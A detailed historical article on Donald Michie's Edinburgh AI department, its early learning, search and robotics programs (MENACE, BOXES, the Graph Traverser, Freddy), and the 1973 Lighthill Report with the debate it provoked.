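# Donald Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh and the Lighthill Report

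## How the department was founded, what its groups did and why they quarrelled

The Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at the University of Edinburgh was the main British centre of early research into artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people. It dates from 1966 and grew out of a small group around Donald Michie, a geneticist and former wartime codebreaker. Much of its money came from the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of university science in Britain. In 1973 the SRC published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who judged the central part of the field a failure, and within about a year the university had broken up and reorganised its AI groups. The department had already split once before Lighthill wrote his survey, over what the research was for and who should run it.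 The usual account instead emphasises overpromising followed by an "AI winter", a period when money and interest fall away after disappointed hopes.

### From Hope Park Square to the department

Michie (1923–2007) had a classics scholarship to Oxford, but went first to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The mathematician Max Newman recruited him there for a mechanised attack on "Fish", a family of ciphers that carried top-level German messages. Michie and a colleague, Jack Good, did much to extend the abilities of the section's new electronic machines, and this work led to the special-purpose computer Colossus. Michie also met Alan Turing at Bletchley, and from then on he remained interested in the idea of machines that learn. He nonetheless went into biology. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* lists a degree in human anatomy and physiology, an Oxford doctorate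 in mammalian genetics in 1953, research in London, and two posts in surgical science at Edinburgh, as senior lecturer from 1958 and reader from 1962.

Michie was a reader in surgical science when he set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963. The fullest short history of what followed is Howe (2007), *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. Jim Howe took part in that history himself, taking over one of the department's groups in 1970 and running its successor from 1977 to 1996. By his account, the university first recognised Michie's group in January 1965, as the Experimental Programming Unit with Michie as director. It then created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966, with the unit as one of its sections. Jim Doran, a research fellow in the unit from 1964 to 1969, recalled those years at a Computer Conservation Society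 seminar. The seminar's programme, *Artificial Intelligence* (2002), mentions an "adventurous and combative atmosphere".

Other sources give different dates from Howe's, and two of the University of Edinburgh's own accounts differ from each other. *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* dates the unit to 1963, the department to 1967 and the School of Artificial Intelligence that replaced it to 1971. *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates the School to 1973. Some of this is only a difference over what counts as a beginning, since the department existed on paper in 1966 but two of its three founders arrived in 1967. The 1973 date for the School is harder to accept, because Howe describes the School as the university's response to a resignation in 1970.

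Two of the founders, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, came from Cambridge in 1967. Gregory was a psychologist who studied vision. Longuet-Higgins was a professor of theoretical chemistry and a Fellow of the Royal Society for his work on molecular structure, who in the 1960s had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. They wanted to set up a brain research institute. Gregory explained in a recorded reminiscence, *Trying to set up a brain unit and moving to Edinburgh*, that Cambridge already had two new subjects to support and would not start a third, that an attempt in Brighton also failed, and that Michael Swann, Edinburgh's vice-chancellor, finally agreed to host them.

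Gregory recalled that the newcomers were offered a large deconsecrated church as a laboratory, but the Church of Scotland withdrew it when it heard they meant to build a robot. They arrived without a building, and Swann eventually found them one that belonged to the army. Williams writes in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* that Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory together held a large SRC grant that paid for the department. Gregory remembered some 60 academics and "lots and lots of money".

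### Machines or minds

The three men shared a grant but disagreed about its purpose. According to Howe, Michie wanted to find design principles for building intelligent robots. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins thought that writing a program to perform a mental process might lead to a theory of how people perform it. The names of their groups reflected this difference. Michie kept the Experimental Programming Unit, Longuet-Higgins called his group the Theoretical Section, and Gregory's was the Bionics Research Laboratory. Bionics is the study of living systems for engineering purposes.

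The alliance looked sensible because the two aims often require the same work. Both need programs that see, remember or understand a sentence. But they differ on what counts as success. An engineer can count a machine that assembles a toy car as a success even if no human being would use its method, but a psychologist learns little from it. A program that makes the same mistakes as a child may be excellent psychology and useless as a product. David Willshaw, who came to Edinburgh as Gregory's doctoral student and soon moved to Longuet-Higgins, described the difference in an interview (Willshaw, Galanos and Yang, 2024). He said that the student of brains has a structure and must understand it, while the AI researcher makes a structure and then tries to use it.

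Bushell, the Royal Society's archivist for modern records, reports in *Brain boxes* (2025) that Longuet-Higgins always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain and did not think it worth researching on its own. In 1969, two years after his arrival, he founded the School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary forum for people interested in the mind. He used "epistemics" to mean building formal models of perception, thought and language, the processes by which people come to know things and pass them on. Willshaw remembered professors from genetics, linguistics, physics, engineering and many other subjects at its meetings, though none from philosophy. The school gave Longuet-Higgins an intellectual base outside the department well before the department broke up.

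### What the groups produced

The best-known early result from the Theoretical Section is an associative memory, which Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins published in *Nature* in 1969. It was designed to store pairs of patterns so that presenting one retrieves the other.

Input lines run across a grid and output lines run down it, with a switch at every crossing. At first, every switch is off. A pattern is a small set of active lines. To store an input pattern with an output pattern, one turns on every switch where their active lines cross, and those switches stay on. To recall the output pattern, one activates the input pattern alone and counts how many active input lines reach each output line through switches that are on. All the active input lines reach each line of the stored output pattern, so the rule is to fire every output line whose count equals the number of active input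 lines.

As more pairs are stored, their switches overlap, and some wrong line will reach the full count by accident. If a fraction *p* of the switches is on and the input pattern has *M* active lines, the chance of this for any one wrong line is roughly *p* to the power *M*. With 1,000 lines in each direction and random patterns of ten active lines, each pair uses 100 of the million switches, and half the switches are on after about 6,900 pairs. A wrong line then fires with a chance of about one in a thousand, so a typical recall returns the right ten lines and about one wrong one.

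No pair has a place of its own in the grid, and one switch may serve many pairs. Longuet-Higgins had earlier looked for this property in holograms, where every part of the plate carries information about the whole picture. The title of the 1969 paper, *Non-holographic associative memory*, reflects its claim that simple switches are enough. In *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang class the device as an early neural network with a Hebbian learning rule, meaning that a connection forms or strengthens when both its ends are active together.

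Geoffrey Hinton, later a central figure in neural networks, began his doctorate under Longuet-Higgins in 1972, just as his supervisor was giving up on such networks. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he recalled years of argument, some of it shouted, over whether his approach was nonsense. Besides memory, members of the Theoretical Section worked on the harmony and metre of Bach, programs for understanding English, and a computer-assisted typewriter with a rudimentary form of predictive text.

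Gregory's laboratory is harder to represent by a single result. Its characteristic idea, set out in his book *The Intelligent Eye* (1970), was that perception resembles forming a hypothesis. The image on the retina is incomplete evidence, and what a person sees is the brain's best guess at the object behind it. This was a good reason to want a seeing machine, since a program would have to make the guessing explicit. Gregory never learned to program properly, which he put down to his duties as head of department. On the practical side, the laboratory made instruments. The engineer Stephen Salter, who had worked with Gregory at Cambridge on a device for taking sharper telescope pictures through a turbulent atmosphere, later helped build Edinburgh's Freddy robots. Nearly forty years later, Gregory judged the whole venture "only partially successful" because neither the computers nor the people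 were ready.

A fourth group worked nearby but outside the department. Bernard Meltzer, an electrical engineer who had turned to mathematical logic, set up the Metamathematics Unit in the mid-1960s to study how computers might prove theorems. In a common method called resolution, the program starts with the known facts and the denial of the statement to be proved. It combines these two at a time, cancelling a claim in one against its negation in the other, until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the denial was false. Large problems are hard for this method because the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the size of the problem, which researchers call a combinatorial explosion.

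Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner addressed this problem in 1971 with a procedure called SL-resolution. Each step must continue from the previous step's result and work on one claim chosen by a selection rule, so the program has far fewer alternatives to try. A restricted version of the procedure became the basis of the programming language Prolog.

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore wanted to prove facts about computer programs, for example that joining lists A and B and then adding C gives the same list as joining A to the combination of B and C. Such a proof needs induction, which means showing that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for any list, it also holds for a list one item longer. Their program, published in 1973, chose the induction automatically from the way the functions were defined. Gordon Plotkin instead developed a method for deriving general statements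 from examples. Given "Ann likes Ann" and "Bob likes Bob", it returns "*x* likes *x*" rather than the looser "*x* likes *y*", which also fits but doesn't capture that each person likes themselves.

Edinburgh's researchers cannot be divided neatly into robot builders and students of the mind, because the members of Meltzer's unit were neither. They needed little equipment, and their work lasted at least as well as anything from the three founders' own groups.

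### A common language and a common machine

These people did share a way of programming. Languages of the early 1960s mostly suited arithmetic, whereas AI programs handle lists, sentences and logical formulas whose size nobody can fix in advance. Robin Popplestone, who designed Edinburgh's language POP-2 with Rod Burstall, described in his memoir *The Early Development of POP* how he had built logical formulas in the part of memory that holds a routine's temporary working, so they vanished as soon as the routine finished. He learned a better method in 1964 at a summer school in Oxford, which had talks on the languages CPL and LISP. POP-2 keeps a structure for as long as any part of the program still needs it. Hinton described the language as a kind of LISP without all the brackets.

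POP-2 ran on Multi-POP, a timesharing system. Most computers of the period processed jobs in batches, so a programmer handed in a stack of cards and came back later for the result. A timesharing computer switches among many users at terminals quickly enough for each to work interactively. This matters in AI because researchers often have to watch a program go wrong before they know what it should do. According to Howe, the Edinburgh system was the second of its kind to open in Britain.

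The computer was also small. Hinton recalled that when he arrived in 1972, about 40 researchers shared its 64 kilobytes of main memory, with a disk of perhaps two megabytes for overflow. An operator ran it during the day and the students at night.

In 1969 Michie and Howe founded Conversational Software Ltd, backed by the investment firm ICFC, to develop and sell POP-2. Howe thinks it was probably the first company anywhere to spin off from AI research. Sales could not cover the cost of development and the company stopped trading, but its POP-2 systems stayed in use in British industry and universities for a decade or more.

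### The workshops and the journal

Edinburgh's meetings did much to build its reputation abroad. Michie's unit held the first International Machine Intelligence Workshop in September 1965, before the department existed, and the proceedings came out in 1967. According to the contents page in the Centre for Computing History's *Machine Intelligence Volume 1*, the topics ranged from picture processing and speech recognition to programming language design, and Gregory, then still at Cambridge, contributed. The workshops became regular and drew visitors from Stanford and MIT, and Gregory called the resulting volumes "a sort of bible" of the subject. The series, with Michie as editor-in-chief, eventually reached nineteen volumes, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page*. Edinburgh also published its own work there. The third volume, of 1968, described a program by James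 Thorne and two colleagues for analysing the grammar of English sentences, a forerunner of a parsing method that William Woods later made famous.

The most influential paper in the series is probably *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which John McCarthy of Stanford and Patrick Hayes, a student of Meltzer's, published in the 1969 volume. They wanted a program to decide what to do by logical deduction from a description of the present situation and of what each action changes. The difficulty is that the program also needs to be told what each action leaves unchanged. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The proof that this works needs a premise nobody would think to state, that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory.

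The number of premises also grows quickly. With 50 possible actions and 200 facts, a programmer might have to write about 10,000 statements that a given action does not change a given fact. McCarthy and Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the difficulty of representing what stays the same without listing it all. Anyone who wanted a robot to plan its actions by logic had to deal with this problem, so the paper was directly relevant to Michie's programme even though it came from the logicians.

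In 1970 Meltzer became founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the workshop volumes, which printed papers brought to a particular meeting, it could take papers from anyone at any time. Kowalski and Kuehner's procedure appeared in its second volume. By then Edinburgh also had a programming language, a company and an annual meeting, but the head of the department central to this work would soon leave the post.

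### The breakdown

Howe writes that disagreement over the nature and aims of AI, and growing disharmony among the founders, marred the collaboration "from the outset". Gregory said that Longuet-Higgins and Michie "didn't get on terribly well". Gregory resigned in 1970 and went to Bristol, where the Medical Research Council funded a Brain and Perception Laboratory for him. His own reasons for leaving were mostly personal. He had given up his own laboratory to administer other people's, disliked the cold and the distance from London, and missed Cambridge.

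Gregory had been department chairman and had handled most of the routine business. According to Bushell, one cause of the growing friction was the question of who should do this work after Gregory left, and another was competition for computer time. The friction became bad enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

It is unclear how far the intellectual quarrel caused the personal one. Willshaw, who was Longuet-Higgins's student, believed that Longuet-Higgins was happy for Michie to pursue a big robot project but did not want to take part himself. Willshaw admitted that he did not know exactly what the disputes were about. If he was right, the two men could have pursued their different aims peacefully for years in separate departments with separate budgets. But Edinburgh had put them under one grant and one administration, with a single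 overloaded computer, so a disagreement about the purpose of AI was liable to become a disagreement about how to divide these resources.

The university's remedy was to turn the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and give each group the status of a department. Michie's unit became the Department of Machine Intelligence. The Theoretical Section became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, "much to the disgust of some local psychologists", as Howe puts it. The Bionics Research Laboratory kept its name and passed to Howe, and Meltzer's unit joined from outside as the Department of Computational Logic. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) blamed Lighthill for the split between those who built useful systems and those who studied the mind, calling it a "shotgun divorce". At Edinburgh, at least, the two sides had been in separate units since the School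 began.

The senior staff kept quarrelling under the new structure. The SRC heard about the quarrels and soon commissioned Lighthill's review. Teaching did not tie the AI groups closely to the rest of the faculty either. According to Howe, they taught only master's and doctoral students until 1974 and left undergraduates to other departments.

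## Michie's learning programs, search programs and the Freddy robots

Michie was working on machines that learn before Edinburgh had a department for them and before he had regular use of a computer. He built the first one out of matchboxes. Over about the next ten years, his group developed a program that balanced a pole, a program that solved sliding puzzles, and a robot that assembled a toy car. All these projects faced the same difficulty, that a program can list every possibility only when the problem is very small.

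### A learner made of matchboxes

MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, plays first in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each matchbox stands for one position in which the machine has to move. It has a drawing of the position on its face and coloured beads inside, with a different colour for each possible move. To choose the machine's move, the operator shakes the box for the current position and tilts it forwards. A V-shaped partition catches the first bead to arrive, and the bead's colour indicates the move. According to Williams and colleagues, Michie used matchboxes because he had no access to a digital computer.

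Positions that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board share a box. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), Michie counted 287 distinct positions. Later accounts usually give 304 boxes, as does *MENACE*, a web page by someone who built a copy in 2016.

The machine learns because the operator changes the beads after each game. If the machine won, the operator adds three beads of the colour played to each box used in the game. If it drew, the operator adds one to each. If it lost, the operator removes the bead that each box produced.

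Symmetry leaves only three different opening moves (corner, side and centre), and the box for the opening starts with four beads for each, so the machine initially has a 4/12 (33%) chance of choosing the centre. If it opens there, this chance rises to 7/15 (47%) after a win or 5/13 (38%) after a draw, and falls to 3/11 (27%) after a loss.

Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, so they change faster. There are three of each colour for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. If three moves are available at the fourth, a loss removes the only bead for the move played, so that move can never come up again, while a win raises its probability from 1/3 to 4/6. Michie wanted later boxes to change faster because the last choice before a defeat is usually the most likely to have caused it.

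Michie graphed the machine's first tournament against a human opponent, with a line that rises or falls after each result. The more detailed tests used a simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. This program multiplied the odds of a move instead of adding beads. For example, a move with a probability of 2/5 has odds of 2 to 3. After a win with a multiplier of 2, its odds become 4 to 3 and its probability 4/7. The multiplier was larger for moves closer to the end of the game.

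In two runs in which the opening player learned against random moves, it never became infallible. Michie thought the multipliers were too strong, so that the program formed preferences too early and never fully lost them. When both sides learned, they were close to expert play after a few hundred games. Michie then changed the program to judge each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a good result for a player that usually lost, but not for one that usually won.

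All this depends on having a separate record for every position, so, as Michie stated, the choice points must be few enough to list individually. Chess has far too many. In a physical task where positions and speeds vary continuously, the positions cannot be listed at all.

### Balancing a pole

In 1968, Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the matchbox idea to a physical task in a program called BOXES. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged to its top. The program can push the cart left or right, always with the same force. A run ends when the pole falls over or the cart hits the end of the track.

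The state of this system consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. BOXES divided each of these four quantities into a few ranges and treated every combination of ranges as a box. Three ranges for each quantity, for example, would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 boxes. For each box, the program recorded how often it had pushed the cart left or right and how long runs had lasted after each kind of push, giving recent runs more weight. When the system entered a box, the program chose the push with the better record, with some allowance for a push it had seldom tried.

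BOXES could not detect a mistake until the run ended, perhaps hundreds of pushes after the one that caused the failure. It dealt with this by averaging results over many runs. A push that is wrong for a given box will shorten many runs. A harmless push may come before a fall once or twice, but it will also come before long runs, so its average will recover.

The programmers defined the boxes and had to compromise on how wide to make the ranges. If the ranges are too wide, one box will contain some states that need a push to the left and others that need a push to the right. Narrower ranges avoid this but create more boxes, so the program needs more runs to gather experience in each.

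### Searching instead of listing

The Graph Traverser, which Doran programmed, was for problems with too many positions to keep a box for each. It was also an attempt at a general program, one that could work on any problem consisting of states and permitted moves between them. In *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program*, Doran and Michie (1966) treated each state as a node of a graph and each move as a line joining two nodes. Solving the problem means finding a path from the starting node to the goal.

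Their main example was the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. The goal is to put the tiles in order clockwise from the top left corner, with the centre empty. The puzzle can be solved from 181,440 arrangements.

The user gives the program two procedures. One lists all the positions that are a single move away from a given position, and the other gives a position a score that estimates its distance from the goal. The search then goes as follows:

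1. Store the starting position with its score.
2. Choose the stored position with the lowest score among those not yet developed, meaning those whose neighbours the program has not yet listed.
3. List its neighbours. Store each new one with its score and a pointer back to the position it came from.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the goal turns up, then follow the pointers back to the start to get the path.

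The next position to develop can be anywhere in the growing tree. If a promising line gets worse, the program drops it and goes back to an older one.

For the eight-puzzle, Doran and Michie calculated the score by adding one count to a weighted second count. The first is the total number of squares separating the tiles from their home squares. The second, taken clockwise round the edge, is 2 for every tile not followed by its proper successor, plus 1 if there is a tile in the centre. Suppose the puzzle is finished except that tile 8 has slid into the centre. The first count is 1. The second is 3, because tile 8 no longer follows tile 7 and the centre is occupied. With a weight of 9 the score is 1 + 27 = 28, although the goal is one move away. The high score does no harm, since the program uses scores only to rank positions.

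The choice of score made a large difference. On twelve starting positions that all need at least 30 moves, the program developed an average of 277 positions and found paths of about 60 moves when it used the first count alone. Adding the second count with a weight of 9 reduced these figures to 66 positions and 43 moves. People new to the puzzle took roughly two and a half to three times the minimum number of moves, while people familiar with it came closer to the minimum, much as the program did. Doran and Michie gave this similarity little weight, pointing out that the program could hold some hundreds of positions in memory, about ten times as many as a person could.

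Their experiments also showed how much work the programmer still had to do. On the fifteen-puzzle, the larger, four-by-four version, scoring positions by a simple count of distances failed in two ways. It left single tiles stranded behind others already in place, and it scored neighbouring tiles in reversed order as nearly correct, although they take many moves to fix. Doran and Michie added a term to the score for each fault and tried 27 combinations of settings. With the best one, the program solved six out of ten starting positions before it reached its limit of 500 stored positions.

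They hoped that the program would eventually adjust its own score. For this they proposed penetrance, the length of the path found divided by the number of positions developed. A low value means that the program developed many positions that were not on the path. The program can calculate penetrance without knowing the shortest path, and in their trials the penetrance of one stage of a search gave a fair indication of how well the next stage would go. But the adjustment would only tune the weights of features that a person had already thought of.

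The Graph Traverser closely resembles A*, the now-standard search algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. *Look-Ahead and One-Person Games* (Rosenberg, 1972) surveyed the two together. Both keep a stock of positions and develop the most promising, but the Graph Traverser ranks a position only by its estimated distance to the goal, whereas A* adds the distance from the start. Suppose one position is 10 moves from the start and an estimated 3 from the goal, and another is 2 moves from the start and an estimated 4 from the goal. The Graph Traverser develops the first because 3 is less than 4, while A* develops the second because its total is 6 rather than 13.

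With the addition, A* always finds a shortest path if the estimate is never too high. Doran and Michie accepted any path that took little searching to find. Their program would always find a shortest path if every position had the same score, but then it would search blindly outwards from the start.

In 1968 Michie also proposed memo functions, which store each result they compute and return it immediately when called again with the same input. Freddy's vision program later used them to avoid analysing the same outline twice.

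### The first Freddy

By the late 1960s Michie's group wanted programs that could deal with the physical world. Its members first tried simulating such a world, then decided that it would be much easier to build a robot and use the real one, as Pat Ambler, one of the robot's programmers, recalled in *Robot memories* (2009).

Freddy I dates from 1969. It stood on a platform three feet across that rested on three steel balls, and small wheels under the robot pushed it around. Switches on its bumpers detected obstacles, and its television camera pointed down at an angled mirror. Jean Hayes, Michie's partner at the time, compared the robot to an arthritic Lady of Shalott, the woman in Tennyson's poem who sees the world only in a mirror. Freddy I had no hand, and its main use was for a program that could learn to recognise irregular objects.

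The next version of Freddy, which the team called Mark 1.5, went on-line in May 1971. Stephen Salter, Gregan Crawford and Harry Barrow built it, and it had a hand as well as cameras. A bridge held the hand above a platform two metres square, which moved in two directions to bring objects underneath. One camera looked straight down and the other looked from the side. The hand had two upright plates, or palms, that closed on an object and lifted it. An upgrade, Freddy II, allowed the palms to tilt and added force sensors that let programs measure the hand's grip, weigh what it was holding and detect collisions. A small Honeywell computer controlled the motors and cameras, and the main programs ran in POP-2 on a larger machine that the robot shared with other users.

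### How Freddy II sorted a heap of parts

The team's most ambitious program was meant to assemble a toy car from a heap of wooden parts on the platform. Ambler, Barrow and colleagues described it in a 1973 conference paper, *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System*, and a fuller version followed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1975. They wanted a machine that could assemble a new kit after a few hours of instruction, which ordinary factory machinery could not do.

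The operator first taught the program to recognize the parts, placing each one under the overhead camera in every position it could rest in, such as upright or on its side, and typing in its name. The program found the light shape against the dark table, traced its outline and any holes, and reduced the outline to a few straight or curved segments. The operator showed it the same side several times, and the program adjusted the stored description to allow for variation. An operator could teach it half a dozen new parts in about two hours, including typing the commands for the hand to pick up each part, turn it over if necessary and set it down in a standard place.

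To recognise a part, the program first compared simple properties such as area, which quickly ruled out most candidates. It then listed every pairing of a segment in the camera image with a stored segment of similar length and curvature. Two pairings were compatible if the image segments lay at about the same distance and angle from each other as the stored segments did. The program looked for the largest set of pairings that were all compatible with one another. If the camera missed a segment, the rest could still match.

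This kind of matching can cause a combinatorial explosion. A set of *n* pairings can contain as many as 3 to the power *n*/3 compatible groups that cannot be enlarged, so 30 pairings could give 59,049. The team kept the numbers down by organising the descriptions in levels. The program matched holes with holes and segments with segments, and it did this only after the simple tests had succeeded.

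The program treated anything it could not recognise as a heap, and started with the smallest. If some part stuck out and there was room for the hand, it gripped that part and pulled it out. Otherwise it felt for the top of the heap and grabbed halfway up, then at the bottom. If this failed too, it pushed the hand through the heap just above the table to scatter it. After each attempt it took new pictures and put any part it now recognised in its place. Ambler and colleagues admitted that this took "a little luck", but reported that it had never failed when the machine had enough time.

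The program did very little planning. After every action it checked a short list of questions, such as whether any parts were still missing or out of place, and used the answers to choose its next action. It largely avoided the frame problem of McCarthy and Hayes because it could look at the table again instead of deducing what an action had left unchanged. Ambler and colleagues thought AI had perhaps put too much emphasis on planning and not enough on "doing".

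### Building the car

Once all the parts were in place, the program stopped using the cameras and worked by touch. The car had seven parts: a body, two axles and four wheels. A small workbench with a vice and an upright wall stood on one corner of the table. The hand put a wheel in the vice and pushed an axle into it. It turned the car body upside down and inserted the axle with its wheel, then did the same with another wheel and axle. It placed the body with these two wheels against the wall, pushed the other two wheels onto the free ends of the axles, and set the finished car on the table.

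The hand was not accurate enough to hit a hole every time. When it met resistance, it drew back, moved a little way along a spiral and pushed again. If it could move forwards, it pressed sideways to test whether it had found the hole. In practice it could search an area four millimetres square in steps of one millimetre.

A programmer wrote this sequence by hand, including the distances and forces, which took about four hours for a new kit. The assembly routines did not use the descriptions of parts that the program had learned during instruction. They could handle small position errors, but the assembly failed if the hand lost hold of a part. The program could not recognise a half-built car or take it apart. Some of the team later developed the robot language RAPT to make this kind of programming less tedious.

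The system completed an assembly about nine times out of ten. It also built the car and a six-part toy ship from a single mixed heap, taking up to 150 pictures. These results are much better evidence of versatility in sorting than in building, because the system needed only new examples to sort a new kit but a new program to build it. Even sorting required light, rigid parts on a dark table, and the program had no real model of three-dimensional shape.

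Accounts of the robot's speed differ widely. Ambler and colleagues wrote that it took "an hour or two" to find and assemble the parts of a structure such as the car or the ship. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours for the car and the ship together and attributes this to the robot's slow movements. The larger figure may include preparation, since two rounds of instruction and programming at six hours each and two assemblies at two hours each would total 16 hours, but this is a guess. The team's figure is the better one for assembly alone.

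### When Freddy built the car

When Lighthill submitted his report in March 1972, the hand-eye robot had been on-line for ten months. The earliest firm date for the finished assembly program is 1973, when Ambler and colleagues presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The biologist Eric Lucey filmed the robot building the car and the ship that same year. According to *The Versatile Assembly Program*, a team member's recollection, the first demonstrations used only the car and the ship came later.

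None of these sources gives the date Freddy first completed a car. The project took one year and about four person-years, so if it finished shortly before the conference, most of the work came after Lighthill had submitted his report. He could have known about the robot and the plans for it, but there is no evidence that he had a working assembly system to judge.

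## The Lighthill Report, the replies and the televised debate

The SRC chose James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, to review the field. He was not an AI researcher; he worked on fluid flow and had founded the study of the noise that moving air makes. The SRC's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, mentioned "plausible charlatans" in a letter to him on 20 September 1971. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar used Lighthill's and Michie's private papers to reconstruct what followed.

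Lighthill agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading and asking questions. He wrote to computer scientists, psychologists and neurobiologists, and visited Edinburgh. Agar suspects that Lighthill got a particularly frank briefing from Alan Cook, an Edinburgh professor who was about to move to Cambridge. Lighthill submitted his report in March 1972. He later said the work had taken 39 full days, for which he charged £491.40.

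The SRC published the report in 1973 as the first part of *Artificial Intelligence: A Paper Symposium*, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces in full. The published version omits Lighthill's specific comments on British projects. Four commentaries follow it, by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland of Sussex, the computer scientist Roger Needham of Cambridge, and Longuet-Higgins and Michie from Edinburgh. Michie had written a detailed rebuttal by August 1972, before he was invited to comment, but left it unpublished. A contact sent him 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the council.

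### Why the SRC wanted a report

Howe attributed the commission to the discord at Edinburgh. Agar argues that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that his conclusions also followed from his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. He had also directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's centre for aviation research. Given this background, he was likely to criticise research on robots that stacked toy blocks, whatever Flowers told him.

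Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. A 1982 letter from Lighthill gives this some support. In it he recalled with satisfaction that his report had let the university reorganise its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". But the letter describes the report's result and was written ten years later, so it is poor evidence of what Flowers intended in 1971.

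Other evidence suggests that the SRC had not made up its mind. In 1972 a panel of its Computing Science Committee recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Flowers planned a group to follow up Lighthill's report, and its proposed members included Sutherland, who became one of AI's defenders. The council also had a financial reason to want advice. Lighthill mentioned a growing number of grant applications, and Bushell adds that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers.

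These explanations are partly compatible. Quarrels at Edinburgh and large requests for money gave the SRC reasons to order a review, and Agar's evidence shows that Flowers influenced Lighthill's views before he started. It does not show that the council had already decided to stop funding Michie, as Haigh claims it had. Haigh cites only Agar in the paragraph where he makes this claim, and Agar's own claim is milder.

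### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, Advanced Automation, covers machines that replace people in particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covers models that scientists can compare with data on real brains and behaviour. He thought both had some respectable achievements, though fewer than researchers had expected.

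The letter B stands for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots". A robot in Lighthill's sense imitates some human ability, such as coordinating hand and eye or using language, without replacing people in any useful work. It needs no body, so a chess program counts. Since such a robot has no use of its own, Lighthill judged it mainly by what it contributed to the other two categories. He concluded that work in category B was failing to connect them, and that the case for treating AI as one field was therefore failing too.

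Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that must find which of its stored facts together solve a problem has about a million possible combinations with twenty facts (2 to the power 20) and about a trillion with forty. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts, because ten more facts multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. Lighthill wrote that this growth had made attempts to prove theorems by pure logic fail and had cancelled out the gains from faster machines.

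Programs avoid some of this search by using heuristics. Lighthill took the word to mean a large store of knowledge that people had gained by solving the same kind of problem. His best example was Heuristic DENDRAL, which worked out the likely structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. It did fairly well because its designers had put in a lot of detailed chemistry. But that knowledge would not help it with other subjects, and programs meant to solve every kind of problem had always been disappointing. Lighthill therefore saw no prospect of a general-purpose system that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

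Lighthill used chess as a test. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. These programs looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a formula that gave different weights to the position's features. People had devised the formula, so Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the computer only with speed and reliability. He made the same point about programs that search graphs. It was a fair description of the Graph Traverser, because Doran and Michie had to invent the terms of its scoring formula.

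Terry Winograd's program at MIT was a harder case for Lighthill. It held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, simulated moving them on command, and queried orders that were impossible or ambiguous. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their confidence in AI as a single field. He praised Winograd's thesis at length in a postscript, but noted that even a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about this tiny world, and that a wider range of subjects would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

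Lighthill thought Winograd's program contributed mainly to the psychology of language, in category C. Sutherland objected that Winograd had relied on ten years of work in category B, including PLANNER, a programming language that was mainly Carl Hewitt's work. The objection is strong because Lighthill himself agreed that the program was a robot in his sense. Crediting category B's best success mostly to category C makes category B look much worse, since its failures still count against it.

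Lighthill predicted that AI would undergo "fission" over the next 25 years. Automation researchers would move closer to engineers and particular industries, and those who modelled the brain closer to psychology and neurobiology. Category B would lose prestige and then money. He acknowledged that decisions by the body he was writing for could strongly affect this future in Britain.

### Whether AI had a subject of its own

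Sutherland kept the three categories but said that B should stand for basic research. He wrote that its aim was to discover what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they had in common. A researcher could study these questions without asking whether a mechanism was the cheapest way to do a job or whether any animal used it. McCarthy made much the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He pointed out that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

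Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers who design aircraft and biologists who study birds share the science of aerodynamics, which wind tunnels are used to test, so it would be odd to call building wind tunnels the bridge between the two groups. Michie likewise wanted to use robots to test a general theory of intelligence. He admitted that this theory was still primitive, which weakens the comparison, since a wind tunnel is most useful to people who already have some aerodynamics to test.

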